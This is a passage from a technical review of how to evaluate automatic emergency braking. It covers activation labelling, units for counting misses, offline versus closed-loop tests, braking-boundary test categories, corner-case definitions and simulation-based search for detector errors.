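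The brake in the corridor study avoids this by staying applied until the vehicle stops, regardless of sensor output. However, it cannot release if a pedestrian turns back, so simulations of such a system provide no evidence about release decisions.

Pham Cong and colleagues' system first examines a low-resolution copy of the image, then looks more closely at places where an undetected object would change the braking decision and at the detections that justify the current braking. With both checks, the system corrected the action in 87–92% of the images where the low-resolution copy had led to a different action from a full high-resolution analysis. Without the check on existing detections, it corrected only 39–44%. A test of when to brake therefore has to include the objects for which the car is already braking, because errors about them can prolong the braking or cut it short.

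### A labelling rule compared with three engineers

Recordings of normal traffic rarely show whether a collision would have happened without braking, because drivers usually brake. Betschinske and Peters therefore reconstructed what would have happened if the driver had not reacted. They ran their simplified AEB on five sets of drone recordings covering about 58,600 kilometres of car travel. The simulated braking had no effect on the recorded cars.

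For each activation, a hypothetical car follows the path the driver actually took, but keeps the acceleration it had when the system predicted the collision. This represents a driver who has not noticed the danger. The other road user moves as in the recording. If their outlines touch, the activation counts as true; otherwise it counts as false. The method assumes that the driver would not have swerved and that the other road user was not reacting to the car, which is reasonable over a few seconds but will sometimes be wrong.

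The system produced 358 brake events. Betschinske and Peters excluded 108 of them because the recording of one of the road users ended before the predicted collision, usually at the edge of the drone's view. Of the remaining 250, 169 came from intersections, where the cars covered only 602 kilometres, and none came from the 35,961 kilometres of ordinary motorway driving. The researchers then excluded another 46 events with possible data errors, most of them because the outlines of two road users overlapped in the recording itself. That left 204 events, of which the rule classified 36 as true and 168 as false. (The high share of false activations is no guide to cars on sale, because the system was designed to be simple and not to perform well.)

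Three people with a background in automotive engineering then watched overhead replays. They rated on a five-point scale whether they would want the car to brake, whether the situation was critical, whether a collision would have occurred without braking and whether the activation was a true one overall. All three gave the same overall rating in 73% of the events, and the same rating on each of the other questions in 69% to 72%. They therefore agreed about as often on whether a collision would have occurred as on whether they would want the car to brake. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.70 for the overall rating. Values above 0.80 usually count as strong agreement.

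The 73% somewhat understates the engineers' agreement, because "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree" counted as different answers. One engineer chose the middle three ratings in 32 events, compared with 3 and 11 for the other two. All three saw only moving outlines, and they might have agreed more often with a view from the driver's seat.

On average, the three engineers' ratings were closer to the rule's classification than to each other's. After seeing that classification, the engineers rated how much they agreed with it. At least one engineer was neutral or disagreed in 21 of the 36 true events and 15 of the 168 false ones.

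In 18 of the 21 disputed true events, the car was still accelerating or had only begun to brake gently, and slight braking (a change of much less than 1 m/s²) would have prevented the collision. In the other three, the collision would have come more than a second later than the system predicted. In all 15 disputed false events, the car passed close to a pedestrian, cyclist or other road user.

The two groups need different remedies. In the slight-braking cases, the label depends on the assumption that the driver would do nothing, but most drivers would at least ease off the accelerator. Requiring a minimum necessary deceleration before an activation counts as true would settle many of these cases. For close passes, someone would have to decide what distance is too close, and Betschinske and Peters found no established threshold that would suit every kind of traffic situation.

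Gong and Wang's second criterion counts an activation as false if the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds, however short the TTC. Together, their two criteria classified 63 of the 123 activations as false and 60 as true. But the radar was not tracking any object ahead in 60 of the 123 activations, and 43 of these still counted as true because the driver was braking and there was no TTC to compare with the limit. Some of these drivers may have been slowing down for a bus stop. In three other activations, the radar was tracking an object at a short TTC, but the activation counted as false only because the driver did not brake. A driver who had failed to notice the danger would not have braked either, and an emergency brake is supposed to help such drivers. Gong and Wang treat their labels as candidates for expert review, since they had video for only one event.

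### The "undecided" label

One way to handle disputed cases is to label them "undecided" and leave them out. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it removes many of the cases near the braking boundary.

Betschinske and Peters' figures show how large the effect can be. Dropping every event in which at least one engineer was neutral or disagreed with the rule removes 58% of the true activations but only 9% of the false ones. The same system's precision then falls from 17.6% (36 of 204) to 8.9% (15 of 168). If the tester instead keeps the disputed events and counts them first as all false and then as all true, precision ranges from 7% to 25%, which shows how much the result depends on the labels.

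Dropping cases that annotators cannot agree on is likely to lower a system's measured miss rate. In the invented example, Model A missed 120 of the 300 near-boundary encounters that required braking, or 40%. Suppose the annotators cannot agree on 60 of the 300, and Model A missed 50 of those. Without them, its miss rate is 70 out of 240, or 29%. Such an overlap between disagreements and misses is plausible because a half-hidden pedestrian is difficult for both people and models.

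Betschinske and Peters classify doubtful activations as false. This is cautious for their purpose, which is to keep any false activation from passing as a true one. Using the same principle to calculate a miss rate would have the opposite effect, because every doubtful case in which the system did nothing would count as correct. A third label for doubtful cases avoids this problem, provided that the tester reports how many cases in each category have it.

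Annotators should label the situation before they learn what the system did, because knowing may tempt them to excuse its behaviour. They then need to find out which object triggered the brakes. Otherwise, as Betschinske and Peters point out, they may accept braking for a non-existent object because the scene was critical for another reason.

### One image, one encounter or one collision

Even with agreed labels, the number of misses depends on what counts as one case. The simplest unit is a single image. In the town-street example, the system had 0.4 seconds to start braking, or four images at ten images a second. If it detects the pedestrian in 36 of the last 40 images, its miss rate per image is 10%. Four misses spread over the approach may do no harm, but four in a row during those 0.4 seconds make the car brake too late.

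A rule based on several consecutive images is closer to how braking systems work. The brake in the corridor study needs two or three consecutive scans before most of its triggers take effect, and SMIRK's developers also set a requirement for short runs of images. Requiring confirmation filters out brief false detections but makes misses more likely. If a detector finds a pedestrian in 90% of images and its errors are independent, it finds her in all of any three given consecutive images only 73% of the time. Errors in neighbouring images are rarely independent, so the true figure has to be measured on recorded sequences.

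The next unit is the encounter. Pham Cong and colleagues report results at several levels for their system on three driving datasets:

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Argoverse-HD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action as the high-resolution analysis, all images | 98.7% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| Same action, images in which the high-resolution action changes | 84% | 83% | 68% |
| Episodes requiring braking in which the system braked | 67.3% | 77.9% | 49.3% |

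The first two rows show how much of the agreement comes from images in which nothing changes. The third is not directly comparable because its labels are based on the annotated objects, not on the high-resolution analysis. The high-resolution analysis triggered braking in only 69.4%, 82.1% and 52.1% of the same episodes, so most of the shortfall in the third row is not due to the system's selective use of high resolution.

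In this study, an episode is a continuous run of images that require braking, and the system misses it only if it never brakes during the run. An episode therefore counts as caught even if the system brakes only briefly or releases the brakes too early. On Argoverse-HD, the low-resolution analysis alone caught 70.4% of the episodes, more than the high-resolution analysis, but only 10.9% of its braking was justified. A stricter rule would require the system to start braking before the last moment for braking and continue until the release condition is met, and would record late starts and early releases separately from complete misses.

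The corridor study shows why late detections should be counted separately from misses. The researchers simulated a vehicle approaching a cylinder at the outer edge of its path, on curves and on a straight road, and compared three ways of drawing the zone that the sensor monitors. With a parallelogram-shaped zone, the system detected the cylinder in every trial, but the vehicle still hit it in 36.1% of trials. On tight bends, the cylinder entered the zone only after the vehicle was too close to stop.

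A collision count also needs a clear denominator, even though collisions seem the most natural unit because the system exists to prevent them. A second zone in the same study, a strip traced by the vehicle's rear corners, had a collision rate of only 1.03%, yet the system failed to detect the cylinder in 57.7% of the trials, all of which would have ended in a collision without braking. The rate was this low only because it covered collisions after a command to stop. A plain count also treats an impact at 5 km/h the same as one at 50 km/h, so *HABIT* adds the estimated probability of serious injury.

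The encounter is the best unit for most purposes because it corresponds to one danger for one person, and the impact speed can be recorded for each encounter. Image-level results still help to show why the system failed.

### Stored images and closed-loop simulation

Testers can run a model on stored images, where its output doesn't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a car, usually a simulated one, so its output affects what the camera sees next. Testing on stored images is much cheaper. Several studies have examined whether the two kinds of test produce the same results, though most concern steering or driving in general.

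Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested three steering models in 90 simulated scenarios, both on stored images and in a closed loop. A model passed the stored-image test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The two tests gave different results in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios, depending on the model. In all but two of these cases, the model passed on stored images and failed in the closed loop. In one scenario, the model's steering error was below one degree in every image, but the errors added up until the car was more than 1.5 metres off centre.

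In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested each of 16 object detectors in the same simulated self-driving system on 36 routes. The detectors' average precision on the recorded data correlated strongly with the number of collisions (0.90, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). Calculating the scores took about four minutes per detector, compared with three days for the driving test. Schreier and colleagues also mention a replication of Ul Haq and colleagues' work that used improved methods and found a closer link between results on recorded data and results in driving tests.

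These results are less contradictory than they look. Schreier and colleagues averaged over all routes and compared detectors, half of which had completed only half their training, so there were large differences in quality to detect. Ul Haq and colleagues compared scenarios for one model at a time and found only weak correlations, below 0.5. They also searched for conditions under which the two tests would agree, but none predicted agreement with a probability above 71%. Stored images may therefore be good enough for choosing between detectors but not for predicting which kinds of encounter will go wrong, which is the purpose of category testing.

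Collision scores from recorded scenes are a particularly weak guide to closed-loop driving performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight driving models. A combined score from recorded scenes had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving scores, but its collision component reached only 0.45. All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that component, so it barely distinguished them, and the closed-loop score also depends on route completion. *iPad* (2025) reports a negative correlation for collision measures across 20 saved versions of each of two designs of its model, and suggests this may be because road users in a recording do not react to the car. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found a weaker link between offline and closed-loop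 results than earlier studies had. A measure based on the model's uncertainty improved the correlation by more than 13%.

Unlike a steering system, an automatic braking system does not change the car's motion until it first brakes, so a recording is a fair test of when braking starts. After that, the recording shows the road from a car that did not slow down as the system would have made it. Decisions to release the brakes therefore need a closed-loop test.

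Pham Cong and colleagues ran such a test for braking on 155 simulated routes, three times each. Their system missed 0.28 required braking episodes per drive and the high-resolution analysis missed 0.33, although the high-resolution analysis had missed fewer on stored images. The closed-loop difference may be due to chance, and that test used a simplified version of the system. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to treat a small lead on stored images as settled.

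### Weighting objects by their relevance to braking

Some researchers keep the image as the unit but give more weight to the objects that matter for braking. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) weights each object by how likely it is to affect the car's behaviour, and uses the weights as rewards for detected objects and penalties for missed ones. Its successor, *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), describes the three factors behind these weights (distance, whether the paths collide, and TTC) and two resulting scores, safety-weighted recall and reliability-weighted precision.

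Suppose a street contains eight parked cars, each with a weight of 0.1, and a cyclist with a weight of 0.9. A detector that misses only the cyclist has an ordinary recall of 89% but a weighted recall of 47%.

The main objection is that someone has to choose the weights. *Object criticality for safer navigation* gives an example in which the distance factor is zero beyond 30 metres. That is enough for a car at 50 km/h, but at 100 km/h the stopping-distance formula gives 48 metres with braking at 9 m/s² and 83 metres at 5 m/s². The distance factor would then be zero for a person the car should already be braking for. A weighted score is also an average, so good results for many objects can offset a serious miss.

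*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* prevents this kind of compensation. In the street scene described earlier, the detector's final score is 0 because one of the road users it missed was a cyclist at risk of a fatal collision. A score of 0 is hard to overlook, but it cannot distinguish this detector from one that found nobody.

Another approach compares what the driving software would do given the true objects with what it would do given the detected ones, so an error that does not change the plan carries no penalty. Schreier and colleagues found that two such measures predicted collisions less well than ordinary average precision, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.65 against 0.90. Weighting average precision by closeness to the car predicted collisions better (0.955), but was a poorer guide to overall driving performance because it favoured cautious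 systems that completed less of the route. These results all come from one planner, and another might depend on different objects.

Measures based on the plan can also leave out important misses. Pham Cong and colleagues give the example of two objects that each justify hard braking. Removing either one leaves the decision unchanged, so a test that removes objects one at a time would score both as irrelevant. If the two are pedestrians and the detector misses one, the car brakes correctly only as long as it keeps detecting the other.

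*Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) calculates recall separately for three groups, without using weights: objects that pose an imminent risk of collision, objects that could collide with the car, and all other objects. Someone still has to define the groups, but correctly detected parked cars in the other groups no longer offset a missed cyclist in the first.

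## Dividing the test data into categories around the braking boundary

Once every encounter has a label and a last moment for braking, a tester can sort the encounters first by the correct action, then by how close they are to the braking boundary, and finally by what makes them difficult.

### Action, margin and reason for difficulty

The first split is by correct action, braking or not braking, because this separates misses from false activations. If a category contains both cases that call for braking and cases that don't, its error rate depends partly on the proportion of each. When the correct action changes during an encounter, for example because a pedestrian turns back, the tester can file the encounter under braking and score the brake release separately.

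Next, the tester separates clear cases from near-boundary ones by a margin, which is the size of the change that would reverse the correct action. For a parked car, the margin is the distance in metres between the car and the edge of the braking vehicle's path. For two moving road users, it is usually a time. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, give a formula for two vehicles whose routes merge. One is at distance xₑ from the merge point and travels at speed vₑ, and the other is at distance xₐ and travels at speed vₐ. The danger zone extends a distance d on either side of the merge point. If neither vehicle changes speed, they can collide only if

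|xₑ/vₑ − xₐ/vₐ| ≤ d/vₑ + d/vₐ

The left side is the difference between their arrival times at the merge point. If both vehicles travel at 10 metres per second and d is 5 metres, the right side is 1 second. With a margin of half a second, the four groups are:

| Difference in arrival times | Group |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 s | Clear apply |
| 0.5 to 1.0 s | Near-boundary apply |
| 1.0 to 1.5 s | Near-boundary release |
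| More than 1.5 s | Clear release |

There is no standard value for the margin, but it should be larger than the measurement error. If recorded positions are often wrong by half a metre, a margin of 0.3 metres can still leave cases in the wrong category. Simulated data avoid this problem. Borg and colleagues divide SMIRK's test data into nine categories and generated those data in a simulator that supplies the true values.

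The last step is to subdivide the difficult cases by what makes them difficult. The reason may be physical (timing, position relative to the path, or change of motion) or related to recognition (what the object is and how visible it is). Braking is obviously right for a pedestrian standing in the middle of an unlit lane, so the case is far from the braking boundary, but her image may be close to the model's decision boundary. Poor visibility is therefore enough to take an encounter out of the clear categories, however far it is from the braking boundary. The tester should measure visibility from the scene or the image, for example by how much of the person is hidden, and not from the model's confidence score.

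### Ten categories in five pairs

The table below applies these steps to encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and parked vehicles. The limits are illustrative. T is the last moment at which the car could still stop before reaching the object, or the point where their paths come closest.

| Category | Rule | Example | Correct action | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, apply | A person or vehicle in the path has a posture, shape or load on a written list of unusual ones | A child crouches in the lane | Apply | Miss, because the detector does not recognise the shape |
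| Identity, release | An object in the path is on a written list of harmless look-alikes | An empty paper sack lies in the lane | Release | False activation for the sack |
| Visibility, apply | At T, more than half of the road user is hidden or the average image brightness is below 51 out of 255; the road user enters the path | A child walks out from behind a parked van | Apply | Miss or late braking |
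| Visibility, release | The view is equally poor, but the road user stays up to 2 m outside the path | The child stays beside the van | Release | False activation, because the system misjudges the child's position |
| Motion, apply | A pedestrian is within 1 m of the kerb during the second before T, then enters the path | A waiting pedestrian steps out | Apply | Late braking, because the system expects her to stay |
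| Motion, release | A pedestrian is within 1 m of the kerb during the second before T, but stops or stays there | The pedestrian keeps waiting | Release | False activation, because the system expects her to step out |
| Timing, apply | Steady motion leads to a collision that a shift of up to 0.5 s would avoid | A crossing cyclist just fails to clear the path | Apply | Miss, because the system predicts a gap |
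| Timing, release | The paths cross, and steady motion leaves a gap of up to 0.5 s | The cyclist just clears the path | Release | False activation, because the system predicts a collision |
| Position, apply | The object extends up to 0.3 m into the path | A parked car sticks out 20 cm into the path | Apply | Miss, because the system places the car outside the path |
| Position, release | The object is up to 0.3 m outside the path | The car is parked 20 cm outside the path | Release | False activation for the parked car |

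An encounter goes into the first category whose rule it meets, reading from top to bottom. An encounter that meets none is a clear apply or clear release case. Counting these two, there are 12 categories. A test with moving vehicles ahead needs its own motion pair, such as a car that brakes hard and one whose brake lights come on while it barely slows. The brightness limit of 51 comes from AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, 2nd revision, Annex 2* (2021), a set of worked examples from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. It divides the scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white) into five equal bands, and the darkest band ends at 51.

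Pairing the categories shows whether the system can tell two similar situations apart. Suppose a test contains 100 pairs, each with a pedestrian who steps out and a similar one who keeps waiting. A system that brakes every time has a miss rate of zero in the apply category, but it gets no complete pair right, and neither does a system that never brakes. In a simulator, the tester can hold the speed, light and clothing constant and change only what the pedestrian does. With road recordings, the tester has to look for encounters that match closely enough.

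The difference within a pair also has to appear in the sensor data early enough before T for the system to react. If the pedestrian steps out after T, the tester should report the pair with the unavoidable collisions, outside the ten categories.

### Published schemes rarely use the braking decision

In most published schemes, the categories are conditions or types of crash. AIST's annex gives the example of an object detector for driving, using BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 road images. It describes each image by attributes such as weather, road type and traffic signal. The attribute closest to a braking decision is the pedestrian's position, which can be "on road" or "on sidewalk". BDD100K does not record this, so the engineers labelled 10,000 images by hand. Even with this label, the car may not need to brake for a pedestrian "on road", who may be two lanes away or already walking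 out of its path.

AIST also lists "risky" combinations, such as a pedestrian on the road at night in the rain, and checks how many images it has of each. It reports the detectors' accuracy by object type, not by whether the car should brake, so it gives no miss rate for apply cases. AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022) comes slightly closer to making that distinction. Its fictional car warns the driver in predefined safety-critical situations, for example when the signal is green but a pedestrian is on the crossing, a combination that at least implies someone should act.

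Other schemes cover only situations that lead to a crash. Hsu, in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, tested 11 cars by day and by night with a pedestrian who crossed from the near side, crossed from the far side, stood in front of the car facing away, or walked away from it. All four scenarios require a response, so the tests can reveal misses, but they include no matching scenarios in which the car should not brake. *PREPER*, a public dataset for testing perception in self-driving cars, also concentrates on pre-crash scenarios.

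The closest published equivalent is the corridor study's set of simulations. The study counts avoidable collisions separately from trials that needed no braking, but does not separate clear cases from near-boundary ones.

A tester who wants to sort existing images will probably have to add labels. Hsu reviewed eight pedestrian datasets published between 2010 and 2020. Three included rain, but none included snowy days or fog. None recorded whether the car was turning or changing lanes, which affects its path.

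### Three definitions of a corner case

Researchers use "corner case" for situations that are unusual in the world, close to a decision boundary, or missing from the training data. The same encounter often fits one of these definitions but not another.

| Encounter | Unusual in the world? | Near the braking boundary? | Outside the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bear stands in a residential street | Yes | No, braking is clearly right | Probably |
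| A pedestrian waits at the kerb | No | Yes | No |
| A pedestrian stands in a snowy lane, and the model was trained on summer images | Not in a cold country | No, braking is clearly right | Yes |

An early definition of the first kind is in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which describes a corner case as a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, adopt this definition and sort corner cases into five levels, from the easiest to detect to the hardest:

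- **Pixel:** dead pixels, or glare at the end of a tunnel.
- **Domain:** heavy snow, or a drive in a country with traffic on the left.
- **Object:** a bear in the street, or a person with a walking frame.
- **Scene:** a fallen tree on the road, or a demonstration.
- **Scenario:** a person who steps out from behind a parked trailer.

*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker et al., 2021) extends this taxonomy from cameras to radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It also adds a "method layer" for cases that arise from uncertainty in the learning method or the data distribution.

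In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object that lists of examples do not scale, because situations on the road vary endlessly. They also argue that such lists are based on what people find difficult, not on what the model has learned. One earlier list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler had automated driving systems that worked only in traffic jams.

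They propose a definition based on the training data instead. A new image (or other sensor reading) x with correct label y is a corner case when P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training data. They distinguish two types. In a "semantic" corner case, something unfamiliar, such as an unknown animal, appears in a familiar scene. In a "co-variate" corner case, the whole image looks different, as in fog, but its contents are familiar. A situation stops being a corner case once developers add enough similar images to the training data.

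The objection is convincing for objects, since nobody can list everything that might lie in a road. It is weaker against categories built around the braking boundary, which cover only the main ways in which a small change can reverse the correct action or a poor view can make the correct action hard to determine. The identity categories rely on lists of objects, so a good result there applies only to the objects listed.

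Schmidt and colleagues' definition also fits emergency braking poorly. A child who runs out between parked cars is a known danger, and the training data may contain many examples. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that such "risky scenarios" fall outside their two types, because the difficulty lies in missing information or in how the car should behave. They leave these cases to future work, although emergency braking is largely intended for them.

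The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because a test organisation usually has no access to the carmaker's training data and so cannot work out which cases are corner cases. The category also changes whenever the carmaker retrains the model, so even the carmaker could not use the category's miss rate to compare the old version with the new one. The definition is more useful for finding gaps in the training data, and developers could use it to choose new cases for the identity and visibility categories.

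The older taxonomy has a different weakness, because its levels do not separate encounters that require braking from those that do not. Breitenstein and colleagues' examples of known objects in unusual places include a fallen tree on the street and a car parked on the pavement. An emergency brake should normally respond to the tree if it is in the car's path, but not to the parked car. The taxonomy therefore works better as a checklist of what makes an encounter difficult, after the tester has sorted the encounters by whether the car should brake.

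### How combinations of conditions multiply

Each of the 12 categories can occur by day or night, in rain or sunshine, and on different types of road. AIST's example shows how fast the combinations multiply. It uses seven attributes:

| Attribute | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Lighting | 3 |
| Road type | 5 |
| Road condition | 4 |
| Signal | 6 |
| Pedestrian | 5 |
| Obstacle | 5 |
| Weather | 6 |

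There are only 34 values in total, but they form 3 × 5 × 4 × 6 × 5 × 5 × 6 = 54,000 combinations. The sample dataset in this example has about 2,000 images, so at least 96% of the combinations have none.

Pairwise coverage, a common compromise, requires every value of each attribute to appear at least once with every value of each other attribute. The seven attributes form 21 pairs, which have 492 combinations of values in total. (AIST gives 542, which does not match its own list of values.) Each test case has a value for all seven attributes, so it covers 21 of these combinations. At least 36 test cases are needed because signal and weather alone have 6 × 6 combinations. The actual number is probably somewhat higher, but still far below 54,000.

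The smaller number of tests is enough only if failures come from one or two conditions at a time. Pairwise coverage can include rain at night, a pedestrian in the rain and a pedestrian at night without ever including a pedestrian at night in the rain. Covering every combination of three attributes would guarantee that this case is included, but the 3,926 combinations require at least 180 tests.

Pairwise coverage of weather and lighting also does not ensure that the test includes both braking decisions in each condition. For example, all the foggy images might show empty roads. One solution is to treat the category as an eighth attribute. The minimum then rises to 72 tests (12 categories × 6 types of weather), and every category appears at least once in every type of weather. This only checks for gaps, because one case per combination is far too few to estimate a miss rate.

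*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses a measure called k-projection coverage to check which combinations of attributes a test set lacks. The combinations are pairs when k = 2 and groups of three when k = 3. Software can then suggest which cases to collect next. Some suggestions are of little use, such as a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow, so an engineer has to filter them by how likely each scene is to occur.

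AIST lists eight combinations that it considers impossible and recommends excluding them from the training data. Some, such as rain on a dry road, are probably labelling errors. But the list also includes a pedestrian on a motorway, and about two of the roughly 2,000 sample images have those labels. People do walk on motorways, for example after a breakdown, and an emergency braking system trained without such images may fail in that situation. A tester should look at these images before deleting them.

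### Whether one boundary test can stand for a class

A more ambitious way to reduce testing is to run only the hardest case in each category. If a car can stop for a pedestrian who appears 14 metres ahead, it should also be able to stop when the same pedestrian appears 20 metres ahead. Braking is monotonic if success in a harder case always implies success in an easier one.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues develop this argument for automated vehicles that must give way. They call one test more critical than another if every safe response to the first would also be safe in the second. For a car waiting to merge into a main road, the hardest case is an approaching vehicle travelling at the speed limit. If the car needs 4 seconds to reach the merge point and the limit is 15 metres per second, it can safely go first only if the other vehicle is at least 60 metres away. The car also needs enough room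 to stop behind any vehicle in front. A test at just over 60 metres could then represent every greater distance. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) uses a similar ordering to generate the most critical cases for which a safe response still exists.

The same idea can guide the choice of tests within a category. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides each continuous quantity into ranges and places tests at both ends of each range, where feasible. It recommends ranges that are consistent with known relationships, for example that a slippery road is always at least as demanding as one with good grip.

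These arguments assume that the system is consistent, a property Li, Sifakis and colleagues call "rationality". They tested eight openly available autopilots for it. Four were modular, with separate components for different tasks, and four were end-to-end AI models. All four AI models failed some easier tests after passing harder ones. Each model did this in one or two of the four types of manoeuvre, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases. Among the modular systems, only Apollo did so, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests.

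Even an irrelevant object could change the outcome. The AI model LMDrive merged successfully ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second vehicle at 45 metres, behind the first, the model waited for both to pass.

Failures were much more common near the point where the correct choice changes from waiting to going. Every autopilot had such failures in at least two types of manoeuvre, and the rate reached 71.5% for one model at junctions with give-way signs. This supports concentrating tests near the boundary, but failures elsewhere show that testing only there is not enough. These systems were deciding when to go, not when to make an emergency stop, so the percentages do not apply to AEB.

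There is also some evidence that pedestrian warnings are inconsistent. Some of the cars that Hsu tested took longer to detect pedestrians who were not crossing, although a pedestrian standing in the lane should be an easier case than one walking into it, because the system does not have to predict any movement. Hsu measured detection by the warning, so the results do not show directly how the brakes would have behaved, but they suggest that a physically simple case can still be difficult for a camera.

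For an emergency brake with a learned perception component, the monotonicity assumption therefore holds only in part. It is reasonable for the brakes and for a hand-written rule that receives correct positions and speeds, and a tester can often confirm it for the rule by reading the code. It is not safe for the camera model, because a pedestrian's distance, clothing and background affect the image in ways that need not match the physical difficulty. Identity doesn't even have an obvious order from easy to hard, because categories such as paper sacks and children have no intermediate cases between them.

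A sensible compromise is to put many tests close to the boundary and spread others across the rest of the category. One or two easy cases are too few to check for consistency. If a system fails 5% of the easier cases at random, a tester needs about 60 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails 1.7%, the tester needs about 175.

### Common faults in the categories

The easiest mistake to make is writing rules that overlap. A child who runs out from behind a van at night could count under visibility, motion and timing. If the tester counts a miss in all three, the category results no longer add up to the overall result. Applying the rules in a fixed order prevents this. The tester can still record the other reasons as tags to look for patterns, as long as each encounter appears only once in the main table.

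Another fault is to move the margins after seeing the results. Model A missed 120 of its 300 near-boundary apply encounters. Suppose its developers then widen the margin, moving 300 clear apply encounters into that category. At the 1% miss rate for clear cases, these add only three misses. The near-boundary miss rate falls from 40% to 20.5% (123 out of 600), although the car brakes as it did before.

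There can be honest reasons for a change of this kind. In AIST's example, engineers removed small objects from the data, partly because overlapping boxes made training harder and partly to focus on objects close to the car. Of the five size limits they tried, removing objects that fitted inside 30 by 30 pixels raised the mean average precision of one detector, YOLOv4, from 62.3% to 72.9%, while a limit of 40 by 40 pixels lowered it to 58.8%. But they removed the small objects from the validation data as well as the training data, so some of the gain may come from an easier test. A limit based on stopping distance, like the one Feifel and colleagues used, would not depend on which value gives the best score. The tester should write down the limit before running the model and, if it later has to change, report the results under both versions.

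Categories can also become too small to score reliably. If the 300 near-boundary apply encounters were spread evenly over five categories, each would have 60, and splitting those evenly into day and night would leave 30. Even if the system missed none of those 30, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

A category can contain many images but few separate encounters. AIST sets a threshold of 100 images for its rare combinations, and suggests filling gaps with frames taken one second before and after an existing image. This turns one image into three, but all three show the same encounter. Generated tests can have the same problem. Li, Sifakis and colleagues cite an evaluation of DoppelTest, a tool that creates driving scenarios, in which 52 of 330 scenarios ended in accidents. Only four of the 52 were distinct, and the rest differed from them only in objects that should not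 have affected the car.

Too many categories can make a test worse at finding failures. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares running an equal number of tests per category with drawing tests in proportion to real driving. If all the failures are in one category, equal division finds more of them only when it gives that category more tests than proportional sampling would. Suppose the category makes up 0.1% of real encounters. With 12 categories, equal division gives it 8.3% of the tests, about 83 times its share of real encounters. With 2,000 categories, it gets 0.05%, half that share.

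The best remedy for a category that is too small is to collect more encounters, including by automated search. Until then, the tester can merge it with another category that has the same correct action, such as a timing category with a position category. Merging an apply category with its release partner would also add cases, but it would mix misses with false activations.

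## Finding difficult cases by simulation and search

Recorded driving contains very few near-boundary cases in which the car has to brake. Betschinske and Peters found only 36 true activations in about 58,600 kilometres. Collecting hundreds of such cases on the road would take a long time, and staging them in real traffic would be dangerous. Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, reviewed 110 studies of corner cases for automated vehicles. They found that researchers usually look for such cases by combining a simulator with a search algorithm that chooses which scenarios to run.

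### Situations in which the detector's answer matters

Dreossi and colleagues look for recognition errors only in situations where the detector's answer decides whether the car crashes. Their method has six steps:

1. State the safety property. In their main example, the distance to the vehicle ahead must always stay above zero.
2. Replace the detector with an imaginary one that is always right, and simulate many combinations of starting speed and distance. Call the combinations without a collision U⁺.
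3. Do the same with a detector that is always wrong, and call the combinations without a collision U⁻.
4. Keep the combinations that are in U⁺ but not in U⁻. This is the "region of uncertainty", where a wrong answer can turn a safe stop into a collision.
5. Generate images of situations in that region and run the real detector on them, without simulating the rest of the car.
6. Put the detector's errors back into the full simulation to see which of them cause a collision. If none does, update the region and repeat.

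In the main example, a simulated car starts up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle and approaches it at up to 64 km/h. The radar has a range of 30 metres, and beyond that the system relies on a camera and an image classifier. The classifier's output therefore matters only when the car starts more than 30 metres away.

Dreossi and colleagues tested two general-purpose classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on generated pictures of a car on a desert highway. They varied the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, and spread 1,000 pictures evenly over the possible combinations. They then interpolated between the results to predict where else each classifier would fail. On 300 new pictures, the predictions were wrong 8.7% of the time for AlexNet and 17.3% for Inception-v3.

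AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, between the two lanes. The full simulation showed that some of these errors led to collisions, and that moving the car to one side prevented them:

| Speed | Starting distance | Position of the car ahead | Smallest gap | Collision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 40 m | Middle | −24.6 m | Yes |
| 43 km/h | 45 m | Middle | −23.9 m | Yes |
| 43 km/h | 45 m | Far right | 9.1 m | No |
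| 50 km/h | 56 m | Middle | −24.4 m | Yes |
| 50 km/h | 56 m | Far left | 12.4 m | No |

(A negative gap means that the simulated car carried on past the position of the obstacle.)

Other errors were harmless. In three more situations, the classifier was wrong but the car still stopped with 7 to 10 metres to spare. Inception-v3 also failed to recognise a car less than 5 metres away, a distance at which the system does not use the classifier.

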